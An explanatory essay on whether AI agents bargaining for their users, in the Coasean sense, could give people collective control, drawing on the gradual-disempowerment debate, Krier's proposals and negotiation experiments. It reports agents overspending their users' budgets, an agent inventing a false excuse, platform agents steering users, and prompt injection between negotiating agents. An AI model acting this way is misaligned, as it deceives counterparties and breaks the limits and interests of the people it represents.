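# Can AI agents that bargain for their users give people collective control?

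## When everyone controls their own AI and nobody controls the result

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for somebody, such as booking travel, writing and running software, or haggling over a price. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal, a term from law and economics. An AI delegate is an agent that represents one principal in dealings with other parties, as a lawyer or purchasing officer does.

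Much AI safety research starts from the relation between one AI and one principal. An AI has intent alignment when it tries to do what its principal wants, even if it fails through ignorance or error. If it is also competent, its principal has individual control, which means they can direct what their own AI does.

People have collective control over an outcome if those affected by it can bring about a different feasible outcome when they jointly want one. They can have individual control without collective control. Every driver in a traffic jam steers their own car, but none of them chose the jam. Obedient AIs could leave their users in the same position on much larger matters. Some writers, including Séb Krier, argue that AI can also solve this problem, because AI delegates could make negotiation so easy that their users strike deals over the overall outcome itself.

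### Ten obedient AIs

Suppose ten firms share the same air. Each has an AI that runs its plant and follows its owners' instruction to make as much money as the law allows. Polluting is legal. It earns the polluter $3 million a year and costs each of the ten firms, including the polluter, $1 million. A firm therefore gains $2 million a year by polluting, while the other nine lose $1 million each.

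That gain of 2 does not depend on what the others do. If *k* of the other firms pollute, a firm gets 2 − *k* by polluting and −*k* by staying clean:

| Other firms polluting | Result if this firm pollutes | Result if it stays clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | −4 |
| 9 | −7 | −9 |

Every AI works this out, so all ten firms pollute. Each firm earns 3 from polluting but loses 10 to the combined pollution, ending at −7. If all ten had stayed clean, each would have ended at 0.

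No AI disobeyed here, misread its instructions or had a goal of its own. Each chose correctly for its owner, since staying clean would have left the firm at −9. A cleverer AI would have made the same choice sooner. Yet the outcome fails a very mild standard, which economists call efficiency. An outcome is efficient when no feasible alternative would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, and here one would make each of the ten firms better off by 7.

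The ten firms can get there with a deal in which each promises to stay clean if the other nine do too. A promise alone is not enough, because a firm that breaks it while the others keep theirs gets 2 instead of 0. But if the contract also fines any polluter 3 and a court collects the fine, cheating yields 2 − 3 = −1, so each firm does better by keeping its promise. The agreement is now binding, meaning that no party can profit by breaking it because a court, a machine or a penalty enforces it. The contract gives the firms collective control in addition to the individual control they already had. Each firm moves from −7 to 0 with the same AI and the same instructions to make money.

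### What Coase claimed, and for what world

The smoke in the example is an externality, a cost or benefit that one party's action imposes on others who did not agree to it. The traditional remedy, which economists associate with Arthur Pigou, was to make the polluter pay through liability for the damage or a tax. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Ronald Coase (1960) objected that this considers only one side of the problem. Smoke harms the neighbours, but banning it harms the factory, and the useful question is which harm is worse. He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would settle that question correctly themselves, whichever of them the law favoured.

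The illustration was a cattle-raiser whose steers stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose a third steer would destroy another $3 of the crop and earn its owner $2 before any payment for damage. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, the third steer would lose money, so the cattle-raiser does without it. If the law lets the cattle roam, the farmer will offer between $2 and $3 to have the steer gone, and the cattle-raiser will accept. Either way, the herd stops at two. If the third steer earned $4 instead, the cattle-raiser would keep it under either rule. The law determines who pays whom, and so who ends up richer, but not the size of the herd.

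The ten firms fit this pattern. An entitlement is a legal right that a party holds before bargaining starts. If every firm has an entitlement to clean air, a firm that wants to pollute would gain 2 but have to compensate nine neighbours who lose 1 each, so it does not pollute. If every firm has an entitlement to pollute, the nine neighbours would together pay up to 9 to stop a polluter who would accept anything above 2, so the air ends up clean in either case.

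The Chicago economist George Stigler named this result the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Economists have never agreed on one wording. Medema (2020), in *The Coase Theorem at Sixty*, found dozens of versions, many inconsistent with one another. In its basic form, the theorem says that if rights are clear and there are no transaction costs, bargaining reaches an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start. Medema's own version adds that the parties must be rational. For the stronger claim that the outcome is the same under every assignment of rights, Medema also requires that differences in wealth do not change what people want, and that no one's valuation is left out because they lack money.

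The Coase theorem depends almost entirely on the assumption that there are no transaction costs. For Coase, these include the costs of finding someone to deal with, telling them the terms, bargaining, drawing up the contract and checking that people keep to it. Software could plausibly do most of this for pennies. Medema shows that if transaction costs cover only these items, the theorem is false, because parties can still bluff, stall or misstate what a deal is worth to them, and so lose bargains that would have helped everyone. The theorem holds only if the costs of information also count and are zero, which means everybody must know everything relevant about everybody else. Critics complain that this reading makes the theorem close to a tautology, and Medema replies that every provable theorem is one.

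This part of the theory matters most for the bargaining answer. An AI delegate that can contact a thousand counterparties in a second reduces the first sort of cost, but it still doesn't know what any of them would really accept. Even low bargaining costs can affect the outcome. Medema notes that when a harm comes in degrees and each further step of negotiation costs something, bargaining stops short of the efficient level, and where it stops depends on who held the rights at the start. Falling costs should bring outcomes closer to the efficient one, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

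This would not have surprised Coase, who gave the costless case 14 of his article's 44 pages and called its central assumption "very unrealistic". He used it as a benchmark. In the frictionless world that economists liked to assume, Pigou's taxes were unnecessary, so any real case for them had to rest on the frictions. In a 1988 passage that *The Real Coase Theorems* quotes, he repeated that the zero-cost world was a simple setting for developing the analysis, not a description of life. In most of the original article, he compares markets, firms, governments and doing nothing, all of which have costs, to find which does least badly in a given case.

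Coase also doubted that private bargaining would work among many people, and all his worked examples have two parties. In a 1959 article on broadcasting, he accepted that large numbers of people and incomplete information could make negotiation too expensive, which strengthened the case for regulation. In the 1960 article he had the same reservation about smoke, the standard example in the field, and wrote that government regulation might well do better there than the market because smoke affects so many people. Anyone who applies his theorem to whole economies of AI users is using it where he trusted it least, and has to show that AI changes the reason for his distrust.

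### Would faithful AIs be enough?

The question became pressing among AI researchers when Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argued that people could lose influence over their economies, cultures and states without any AI seizing power. They give two reasons why these systems serve people tolerably well today. The first is that people deliberately steer them by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The second, less obvious reason is that economies and states need people to do the work. Around 60% of US national output goes to pay for labour, and a government that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content.

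If AI does the work better and for less, the second reason fades, which also weakens the first. Strikers have no leverage if their employer can replace them. People without wages have less to spend, so their purchases have less influence. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Meanwhile, companies that insist on close human oversight lose ground to competitors that let their AI decide. As with the ten firms, each company benefits from handing over control whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

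Kulveit and colleagues conclude that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions are not enough. They use "alignment" more broadly, to mean how well any system, whether a chatbot or an economy, satisfies what humans want. By that definition, every AI in a country could be aligned while its economy was not. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, went further in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* by considering a case in which everyone has a superhuman AI that obeys only its user. He argued that each person, company and government would still have to put its AI in charge and stop intervening, or lose to those who did.

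Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the online discussions that followed, arguing that if AIs really served the people they worked for, those people would ask them where a given way of running a company or a country was heading. If told it would end with humans out of power, they would choose another. Shareholders, directors and officials all want to keep their power, and each could have an AI representative to protect it. Greenblatt's argument requires only that these people be selfish and well advised, not that they cooperate. Another participant compared such an AI to a pair of prosthetic legs, which strengthen the user without carrying the user off anywhere. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* reaches the related conclusion that the convincing versions of the story either depend on misaligned AI after all or end with power in the hands of a few humans.

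One reply to Greenblatt imagined two competing teams. Team A's members tell their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's members ask for the same, on condition that they stay in charge. Team A wins, but its members no longer control it. Greenblatt answered that the condition puts team B at almost no disadvantage, because an aligned AI can compete just as hard for B and defer to its members only on how to eventually use the team's gains. That seems right if the AI is as trustworthy as Greenblatt assumes, and it is a good reason to doubt that obedience itself is a handicap.

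It does not apply to the ten firms, though, whose AIs deferred to their owners from start to finish. Greenblatt partly conceded the point, accepting that problems which need coordination might be an exception and that everyone's pursuit of power could in principle leave everyone with next to nothing, but saw no plausible way for that to happen. Greenblatt also claimed only that *some* humans would stay in control, and did not think the typical person should find this reassuring. If a few hundred shareholders command everything, humans hold power, but most of the people affected have no collective control.

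David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, responded to the objection in a comment under Mowshowitz's post. He wrote that Greenblatt had correctly read the paper as claiming that even fully aligned personal representatives will not necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. Duvenaud was not certain of this, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder "as everyone gets smarter together".

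Smarter delegates could make coordination easier or harder. They can find trades that their principals would have missed, draft the terms and watch for breaches. They can also bluff better and find cleverer ways to bind themselves to a position before the other side does, a worry Duvenaud illustrated with AI diplomats in an arms race. Intelligence improves both sets of abilities, so the outcome depends on the balance between them. In another comment, Duvenaud said that escaping a race to the bottom carries a "tax" for coordinating. If the tax is low, people might be fine, but if it is high they may "walk into a trap with eyes wide open". This is very nearly Coase's question about transaction costs, so the bargaining proposal directly answers the paper. If AI brings the tax close to zero, Greenblatt's optimism extends to the coordination problems where it was weakest.

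Neither side of that exchange had measurements, and Duvenaud remains pessimistic despite the doubt about the crux. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud restated the thesis and put the chance that much of what humanity values is destroyed by 2100 at 70 to 80%. That estimate is one informed person's judgement. The crux is more tractable, because people can study how well AI delegates bargain and what stops them.

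### What the bargaining answer needs

The ten-firm contract worked because the example quietly supplied everything it required. A general answer has to supply six things for real.

Collective control through bargaining requires AIs that faithfully represent their users, since a firm whose AI trades away its interests has lost even individual control. It also requires honest bargaining, or some arrangement that works without honesty. A firm that gains 2 by polluting can claim that it gains 8, and collect 8 for not polluting from its nine neighbours, who would otherwise lose 9 between them. But if it claims to gain 11, the neighbours will conclude that polluting is worth more to the firm than clean air is to them. They will let it pollute, and all ten will miss a bargain that would have helped them.

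Everyone whose actions matter also has to take part. If nine firms sign and keep a pact, the tenth can stay out, pollute, and finish at 2 while each of the nine finishes at −1. The nine may well put up with this because they are still far better off than at −7, and each firm would rather be the tenth. Enforcement also has to be strong enough to deter firms from polluting. In the example, any fine above 2 was enough, but somebody had to detect the smoke and collect the money.

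The parties must also start from positions they can tolerate. A party's disagreement point is what it gets if no deal is made, and for each of the ten firms this was −7. If one firm had perfect air filters, so that pollution never harmed it, its disagreement point would be 3. It would then sign only if the others paid it more than 3, and they would have little power to refuse because they would still get −7 without a deal. If the parties were people, those with the least to fall back on would get the worst terms. Duvenaud's comment includes a parable about monkeys whose loyal human advocates cannot save their forest.

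Last, the deal has to include the people it affects. Suppose the ten delegates find a bargain that suits their firms better than the clean-air deal. The firms will share a tall chimney that carries all the smoke to a town downwind, so each firm keeps its 3 and avoids the smoke. Every delegate was faithful, nobody lied, all ten signed, and the court will enforce the terms. The firms get exactly the outcome they jointly wanted, but the townspeople, who breathe the smoke, had no delegate in the negotiation.

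## How bargaining between AI agents is supposed to work

The fullest case for the bargaining answer is Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, a 2025 essay. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind and wrote it in a personal capacity. He objects that when some people's actions harm others, governments usually respond with one rule for everybody, such as a ban or a tax. The officials who write the rule can't know how much each person minds the harm, or how badly each offender needs to cause it. People know these things about themselves, and Krier thinks societies settled for central rules mainly because transaction costs kept people from making their own deals. He expects AI delegates to remove most of those costs.

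### From a preference to a kept promise

A delegate first has to learn what its principal wants. Krier imagines it learning from conversations, adjustable settings and experience. It might learn that its principal can put up with loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday, would share a car to work if that added less than ten minutes, and would pay a fraction of a cent more for clean electricity outside peak hours. Nobody tells the council such things today because spelling them out takes more effort than it is worth, but telling a delegate that understands ordinary speech would take little effort.

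An agent can still misjudge what its user wants. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues on markets full of AI agents, gives two reasons: people cannot state their preferences completely or consistently, and the agent can misread what they do state. The risk is greater when the user cares about more things. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale. A buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout and dozens of other things, so is much harder to represent. People's preferences about their neighbourhood seem more like the buyer's than the seller's.

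Next, the delegate has to find the other people affected. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 set of designs from the research organisation Forethought, includes a searchable registry of wants and offers. Delegates would see just enough about a possible partner to decide whether to look further. Software can check thousands of contacts at almost no extra cost, far more than the handful a person can follow up. But the data are sensitive, and an open registry would make surveillance easier, while a sealed one could help criminals find each other.

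The agents then exchange offers. Human negotiators are expensive and want to finish, and standard bargaining models assume this impatience. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent is limited by computing power rather than time, so it can hold many negotiations at once and start them very early, for example in January 2026 for a summer rental in 2027. Krier thinks agents might do for pennies what costs $10,000 in legal fees today. People could then negotiate over harms that are now too small to be worth discussing. *Scaling Trust* (2026), the thesis of a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives the example of two pence worth of pollution.

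If the outcome affects many people, their delegates have to form a coalition. Organising one takes work, because someone has to hear everybody out, find a position that most can accept, and redraft it when people object. Forethought sketches an AI facilitator that interviews between 3 and 300 people in private, maps where they agree, circulates a proposal and revises it when people complain. The software can hold all the interviews at once, whereas a human facilitator would have to hold them one after another.

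Finally, the parties commit to the deal and check that each side keeps it. Delegates can draft a contract in seconds and put the payment in escrow, where a third party holds it until the other side performs. ARIA also hopes to use abilities human negotiators lack. Two delegates could inspect each other's code before they agree, or a lender's delegate could prove cryptographically that it had deleted an applicant's financial history after the decision. Monitoring gets cheaper because software can read records around the clock. Forethought imagines an AI auditor that examines a firm's confidential files, reports on the questions both sides agreed to ask, and then deletes its copy.

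Nearly all these savings come from using AI in place of human labour, which Shahidi and colleagues note is often the source of transaction costs. Replacing labour does not give anyone a reason to be truthful about the lowest price they would accept, which is the part of the theory that Medema found so troublesome.

### The truck and the factory

Krier's main example is a delivery truck whose planned route passes the home of a child with asthma. The family's delegate broadcasts a high price for diesel vehicles entering the street, and the neighbours' delegates broadcast theirs. The truck's delegate adds up the prices and compares the total with the cost of going another way. The truck pays the residents a "clean air fee" if driving through is cheaper, and otherwise takes the detour.

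He gives no figures, but a simple example shows the appeal. Suppose thirty households live on the street and the detour would cost the truck an extra 90p. If every household asks for 2p, the truck pays 60p and drives through. If the family with the asthmatic child asks for 50p instead, the total comes to £1.08 and the truck goes round. A ban on trucks would be wasteful in the first case, since it would impose a 90p detour to prevent 60p of harm, and having no rule would be wasteful in the second. The fee avoids the waste in both cases, provided that the households set their prices honestly.

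The price can also fall. If a neighbour is in labour and needs the fastest way to hospital, Krier expects the other delegates to drop their prices to zero or even pay to clear the road, because their users want the neighbour to get there. He would apply the same idea in his old London neighbourhood, which annoyed taxi drivers and local merchants by closing its roads to cars at certain times. Taxis could pay to drive through instead.

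The truck has to satisfy all thirty households, because it can't leave anyone's air out of the deal. The households therefore don't keep each other's prices down, as bakers do in an ordinary market, where a shopper who finds one too expensive can go to the next. Only the cost of the detour limits what the households can charge in total, so each has a reason to ask for as much of the truck's 90p as it thinks it can get. Krier describes the same problem for a developer who needs every homeowner's consent, and proposes that the homeowners form a bargaining club that makes a single joint offer.

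In the factory example, delegates let people bargain who otherwise could not have. A factory plans to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Krier observes that a multinational polluter is more likely to get away with building in a Brazilian favela than in the Hamptons, even if the harm to the favela is greater. He attributes this partly to the difficulty of organising. With delegates, the 10,000 residents could form a coalition "in a nanosecond" and announce one collective price for accepting the pollution. He compares the result to a union.

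If the extra smoke costs each of 10,000 residents $300 a year, none of them would hire a lawyer over it, yet their combined loss is $3 million. A factory that would gain $5 million could pay the coalition $4 million and leave everybody better off. A factory that would gain only $2 million would drop the plan. Today both factories might go ahead, because neither has to compensate the residents.

Besides speed, the coalition needs its members to agree on the total and how to divide it, and Krier doesn't explain how they would do so in the factory example. They also need something to withhold, as a union can withhold labour. These residents can withhold only their consent, which matters only if the law requires it. Krier assumes that it does by describing a price "to accept this pollution". If the factory is already entitled to emit, the residents must raise more than $2 million among themselves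 to stop even the less profitable plan, and each of them would rather the others paid.

### Payments for some matters, votes for others

Bargaining by payment favours people with money, so Krier proposes giving each person an equal vote on community matters. Commercial matters such as delivery routes would still go to whoever is willing to pay more. On community matters, agents would deliberate and vote for their users, and could do so continuously instead of once every few years. An agent could also pass its user's vote on a particular subject to someone the user trusts, an arrangement known as liquid democracy.

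The two modes can give opposite answers. Suppose a plan would benefit 90 residents by $10 each and cost the other 10 residents $200 each. In a vote, it passes by 90 to 10. Under payment, it fails because the winners could offer at most $900 and the losers would want $2,000. A lot therefore depends on who decides which mode applies. Krier writes that agents can switch between them "depending on the issue at stake", but he gives no rule for sorting the issues, and his own examples show that sorting them is hard. He names neighbourhood character as a matter for equal votes, but soon afterwards he uses payment to settle a dispute over a developer's plan to put an ugly building in a residential neighbourhood.

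Voting also differs from a Coasean bargain, which anyone can refuse and from which everyone who signs expects to gain. A majority vote binds the minority, and the majority owes them nothing in return. Voting may still be a good way to give people collective control, but that control would come from democracy rather than bargaining, with delegates making it easier to take part. Krier concedes that voting through delegates could give people who oppose every new building a more powerful way to block construction, and he doesn't want delegates micromanaging nuclear safety or monetary policy.

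Equal votes also require each delegate to represent one real person. Shahidi and colleagues warn of Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many, and expect AI agents to make these attacks harder to detect. One remedy they describe is a system that scans people's irises to confirm that each is a unique human. The factory's 10,000 residents would need a similar check, or their coalition might include thousands of fake members.

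### What Krier leaves to politics

Krier acknowledges that the scheme can't settle who holds which entitlement, for instance whether people have a right to make noise or a right to quiet. The delegates need to know this before they start bargaining. He calls it a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that centuries of law have already produced, and leave changes to democratic politics.

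Who holds the right at the start can affect the outcome of the bargain as well as who pays. A poor farmer might sell a rich factory the right to pollute for very little because the farmer needs cash now. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. Krier accepts that both can change the outcome, so he does not rely on the stronger version of the Coase theorem, which says the outcome is the same whoever starts with the right. He leaves open whether an agent should correct its user's endowment effect or represent it faithfully.

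Krier keeps some things out of the bargaining. If the trucking company agrees to the fee and then refuses to pay, the residents need a court. A better offer won't stop a person who plans to release a pathogen, and Krier wants the state to prohibit and prevent such acts, not put a price on them.

In Krier's arrangement, a delegate would obey the law first, then the terms of the company that provides it, and within those limits its user. He admits that designing an agent to serve its user, and showing that it does, is the hardest part in practice, but he expects competition to drive out agents that fail to serve their users. Shahidi and colleagues give a reason for doubt. A shopping platform may supply the agent itself, and that agent may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. The platform might also shut out agents that users bring from elsewhere.

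### A mediator in the middle

Krier's truck and residents deal through posted prices. That works when price is the only question, but many agreements have dozens of terms, and each side could concede some to gain on others. Forethought's design for automated negotiation suits these better. Each principal speaks openly to their own delegate, which reads the relevant documents and asks about anything unclear. The delegates then communicate through a neutral AI mediator, which can receive private information from each side without leaking it to the other. It looks for deals that everyone would like. Each delegate then brings back a proposal and explains why getting more would be difficult, and its principal decides.

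The mediator could also limit the damage from bluffing. If a seller would accept $60 and a buyer would pay $100, a mediator that has both limits can tell at once that a deal is possible. But the buyer and seller may lie to the mediator instead. Forethought acknowledges theorems showing that lying will sometimes benefit a party, unless the system gives up many good deals to prevent it. It aims only to make lying rarely worthwhile, or to make it hard for a party to tell when lying would help.

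Forethought does not think the technology is ready for high-stakes bargaining. Today's systems are not secure enough, and nobody has worked out how to get an AI to serve its user's deeper interests instead of pleasing them in the moment. Forethought suggests practising on small matters, such as the office thermostat.

Forethought also worries more than Krier does about what happens if the tools succeed. Software that helps people find partners, negotiate in confidence and verify each other's promises would also help companies fix prices and small groups plan coups. The term "defense-favoured" in Forethought's title means choosing designs that are less open to this kind of abuse. The ten firms in the earlier example could use the same mediator to agree on either clean air or the tall chimney.

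### When everybody has a delegate

An AI agent that negotiates tirelessly gives one person an advantage, but it is less clear what happens when everyone has one. Shahidi and colleagues (chapter last updated August 2026) warn in particular of congestion and price obfuscation.

Job applications illustrate the first problem. A delegate can write a tailored letter to every employer in the country, so each applicant benefits from using one. Employers then receive far more applications, spend more on sorting them, and find it harder to pick the right person. A tailored letter also no longer shows that the applicant cared enough to write it. The ten firms face the same problem, and Shahidi and colleagues conclude more generally that agents can be worth adopting for each user while the overall result is worse than it could be. Bargaining over externalities could suffer in the same way. If lodging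 a claim takes no money or effort, a truck operator might face demands over harms that residents have never noticed.

Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making such actions costly again, for example by charging people for each post. They cite the internet company Cloudflare, which now lets website owners charge AI agents for visiting their pages, and call the logic Pigouvian. Such a charge is therefore one remedy for an externality that bargaining agents create, even though Coasean bargaining was supposed to make charges of this kind unnecessary.

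Some sellers profit from price obfuscation, which means confusing customers by making prices hard to compare. An agent that checks every offer threatens those sellers, which gives them a reason to make prices even more confusing. Many economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely failed to, as Shahidi and colleagues point out. They still think that agents could bring large gains, but they regard the net effect on welfare as an empirical question.

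### What the British government is paying for

ARIA, a public body, is trying to build tools that let AI agents bargain for their users. It divides the problem into alignment (whether agents know what their users want), intelligence (whether they are capable enough) and coordination (whether they can deal safely with others whose aims differ). It leaves the first two to the AI industry and funds only the third, because it believes work on coordination can start even with "stupid" and "misaligned" agents. The tools it wants would turn a user's vague wishes into a precise policy, negotiate a joint policy with other agents, choose a secure way to carry it out, and report back in a form that the user can check.

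ARIA announced a budget of £49.8 million in its *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026). Its *Funded projects* page lists nine teams in the first cohort, seven building tools and two working on theory. Most of the work concerns security and verification. Martin Kleppmann of Cambridge and Martin Pompéry of the SINE Foundation lead a centre for cryptographic trust infrastructure, Tariq Elahi's group at Edinburgh is building an agent that reasons about security, and another Cambridge team is putting watermarks into robots' movements. The theory teams are studying whether confidentiality can be built into AI, and models that produce a checkable proof with each answer. ARIA is still accepting proposals and awards grants quarterly.

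ARIA is also preparing a testing ground, the Arena, which it first planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026 and now expects to open in early 2027. It describes the Arena as a physical space in the UK where AI agents will run organisations in a small economy, trading, operating machines and selling real products, while rival teams earn rewards for exposing their weaknesses.

The funded project closest to bargaining is Dovetail, in which Samuele Marro of the Institute for Decentralized AI is automating the design of rules for how agents interact. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, an interview about an earlier ARIA project, Marro reports that two agents that don't trust each other can negotiate a useful contract and then write it as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out the terms automatically. Marro says the next step is agreements among 10, 100 or 1,000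 agents.

### Three claims that need separate support

Marro's distinction between two agents and a thousand is easy to overlook in this literature, which contains three separate claims: that AI delegates make more two-party deals possible, that they make deals among thousands of people possible, and, most ambitiously, that such deals together give people collective control.

The example of the ten firms shows why success with pairs proves little about larger groups. If two of the firms agree to stay clean while the others pollute, each gives up the 2 it gained by polluting and recovers only the 1 it was losing to the other's smoke. Both end up worse off, so no pair would sign and the pollution would continue, even if negotiating and signing were free. Three firms would break even, and at least four must sign for each signer to gain.

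Large deals don't guarantee collective control either. All ten firms agreed to build the tall chimney, but it sent their smoke to the town downwind. People also need some control over which entitlements the bargaining starts from, and Krier himself leaves that to politics.

| | More two-party deals | Deals among thousands | Collective control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krier | Yes | Yes | Yes, with courts and democratically chosen rights |
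| Shahidi and colleagues | Yes, mainly in markets | Large matching markets, not joint agreements | Not claimed |
| Forethought | Yes | A hope, with group designs for up to 300 people | Possible, with a serious risk of abuse |
| ARIA | Yes | A research goal | An aspiration |

Shahidi and colleagues come close to reversing the third claim, because they conclude that the effects of AI agents will depend on collective choices about how to design agents, organise markets and regulate both. In their account, people need collective control before the bargaining can go well. Forethought thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for getting through the arrival of powerful AI safely, but warns that whole societies may adopt the tools more slowly than businesses. ARIA writes that networks of agents could be "enabling us to achieve collective goals" but gives no further argument for this.

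Only Krier really argues for it. He wants governance to move from "centralized coercion to decentralized negotiation", and he expects this to happen gradually. People would first let their delegates settle the office thermostat and household chores, then parking disputes, then planning conflicts, and eventually the funding of national public goods and perhaps disputes between states. Trust in the delegates may well grow this way. But people who share an office are few, all have a say about the thermostat, and will see each other again the next day, and little of that is true of a city and its factories.

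## How well AI agents bargain for people today

AI agents can already buy and sell ordinary goods for people without supervision. They usually reach a deal, both in tests with real belongings and in thousands of simulated negotiations. Few researchers have tested whether agents can reach agreement about something that many people share, such as the air around ten firms, and the results are mixed.

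### An office market run by agents

The most realistic test so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a week-long market that the company ran for employees in its San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of the 69 volunteers for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's Slack. No employee approved a deal or intervened in the bargaining. Anthropic says it does not think people should use agents this way in the real world.

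The agents found one another among more than 500 listed items, haggled in ordinary English with no fixed procedure for making offers, and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The people they represented then met to hand over the goods. This supports Krier's expectation that software can search and haggle cheaply. Participants were mostly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

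The short interviews left gaps in what the agents knew, though. One man's agent judged his taste well but didn't know what he had at home, so it bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In a negotiation over a day out with a colleague's dog, an agent excused its late reply by saying it had been busy moving house.

Such errors did little damage among colleagues trading small items with their employer's money. Anthropic also did not try to create a competitive market, and its volunteers were unusually willing to trust an AI. An agent bargaining over what happens on someone's street would need to know far more about the person it represents, and would face parties with more reason to exploit its mistakes.

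### What a better agent is worth

Anthropic ran a second experiment without telling the participants. It set up four parallel versions of the market with the same people and items, and only one led to real exchanges. In two versions, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest, instead.

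People completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Anthropic cautions that the average price gaps may be too high, because Opus agents may have found better opportunities as well as bargained harder.

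*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when nine older models haggled over the prices of real cars, homes and electronic devices. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's agent knew the buyer's budget. Compared with deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators tested, buyers with weaker agents paid 1 to 2% more, and sellers with weaker agents received 7 to 14% less.

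Newer models make fewer costly mistakes, but a more capable model doesn't always get the better deal. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer's agent had information about demand for the product that the seller's agent lacked. The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the gain that a perfect contract would have produced, before counting any cost of delay. Among the weakest models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6% for the middle tier and none for the best models.

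The split of the gain between buyer and seller depended heavily on which company made the model. When a model bargained with a copy of itself, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's. Alibaba's best model was highly capable, but it was the worst seller against other companies' models and kept only 27% of the gain. So buying the most capable agent helps a user avoid a terrible contract, but the user may not get a good share of the gain from a sound one.

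Studies disagree about how much a principal's instructions matter, possibly because they tested different kinds of instructions. In Project Deal, some people made loose requests about tone, telling their agents to bargain aggressively. This had no statistically significant effect on whether they sold their items or what prices they got, once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Liang and Xu gave both sides exact figures for how much each lost by waiting, and found that the patience written into an agent's instructions affected the split more than anything else they varied.

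*Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote and refined instructions for agents that then held about 120,000 negotiations. Warmth, dominance and planning affected the results, as they do among human negotiators. The results were also affected by prompt injection, in which one side slips text into a message to make the other side's agent do something its user doesn't want.

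### Broken limits and missed deals

An agent should at least respect the limits its user sets. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the small model Qwen2.5-7B went over its buyer's budget in about 12% of cases, and the much stronger o3 still did so in 2.7%. Some agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the listed retail price. The average discount was also nearly 9 percentage points smaller when agents had the most generous budgets than when they had the tightest. A user who sets a generous budget may therefore pay a higher price, even if the agent stays within it.

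Agents can also fail to make deals that would benefit both sides. Zhu and colleagues saw buyers' agents keep asking for a discount after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation reached its 30-round limit. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) describes a subtler failure that can happen when different people build the two agents. For example, an author's agent might offer a discount only after three refusals, while the agent of a company that wants to use the author's work walks away after two.

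Suppose the author's agent asks for $10 and would drop to $6 after the third refusal, while the company would pay up to $8. Any price between $6 and $8 suits both. The company's agent refuses $10 twice and leaves, so the author's agent never offers $6. The deal fails even though each rule is sensible by itself and both agents followed their instructions exactly.

Jurcys and Fenwick, who are legal scholars, give two more examples, both hypothetical. If a dozen agents ask to license the same work at once, the author's agent may take this as a sign of high demand and raise its price until all of them leave. If a work has two authors, one author's agent may grant permission while the other's refuses. The 98.9% agreement rate suggests that language models, which can adapt as they talk, rarely fail to agree in these ways when they bargain in pairs. But Liang and Xu wrote the instructions for both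 sides, and every agent in Project Deal ran on one company's models. Mismatches are more likely when rival firms build the agents and keep their rules secret.

### From two parties to six

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared how people and two kinds of software bargain under the same rules. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. Green chips are worth 50 cents each to everybody, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 a chip. If one player values blue chips at 20 cents and another values them at 90 cents, both can gain when the first sells blue chips to the second for green ones. Players take turns proposing a total of nine trades.

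The researchers recruited 216 people, then gave the same starting positions to groups of language models and to groups of statistical agents they had built for this game. They scored each group against the largest total gain possible without leaving any player worse off. With three colours of chip, people achieved 59% of that maximum and OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved 62%. Across the versions of the game, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved 42 to 45% and the statistical agents achieved 74 to 80%.

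People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for. The language models offered more than they requested, sometimes five chips for one, and other language models readily accepted. The statistical agents used each acceptance or refusal to estimate what the chips were worth to the other players. They asked for more chips than they offered, even though these offers were often rejected.

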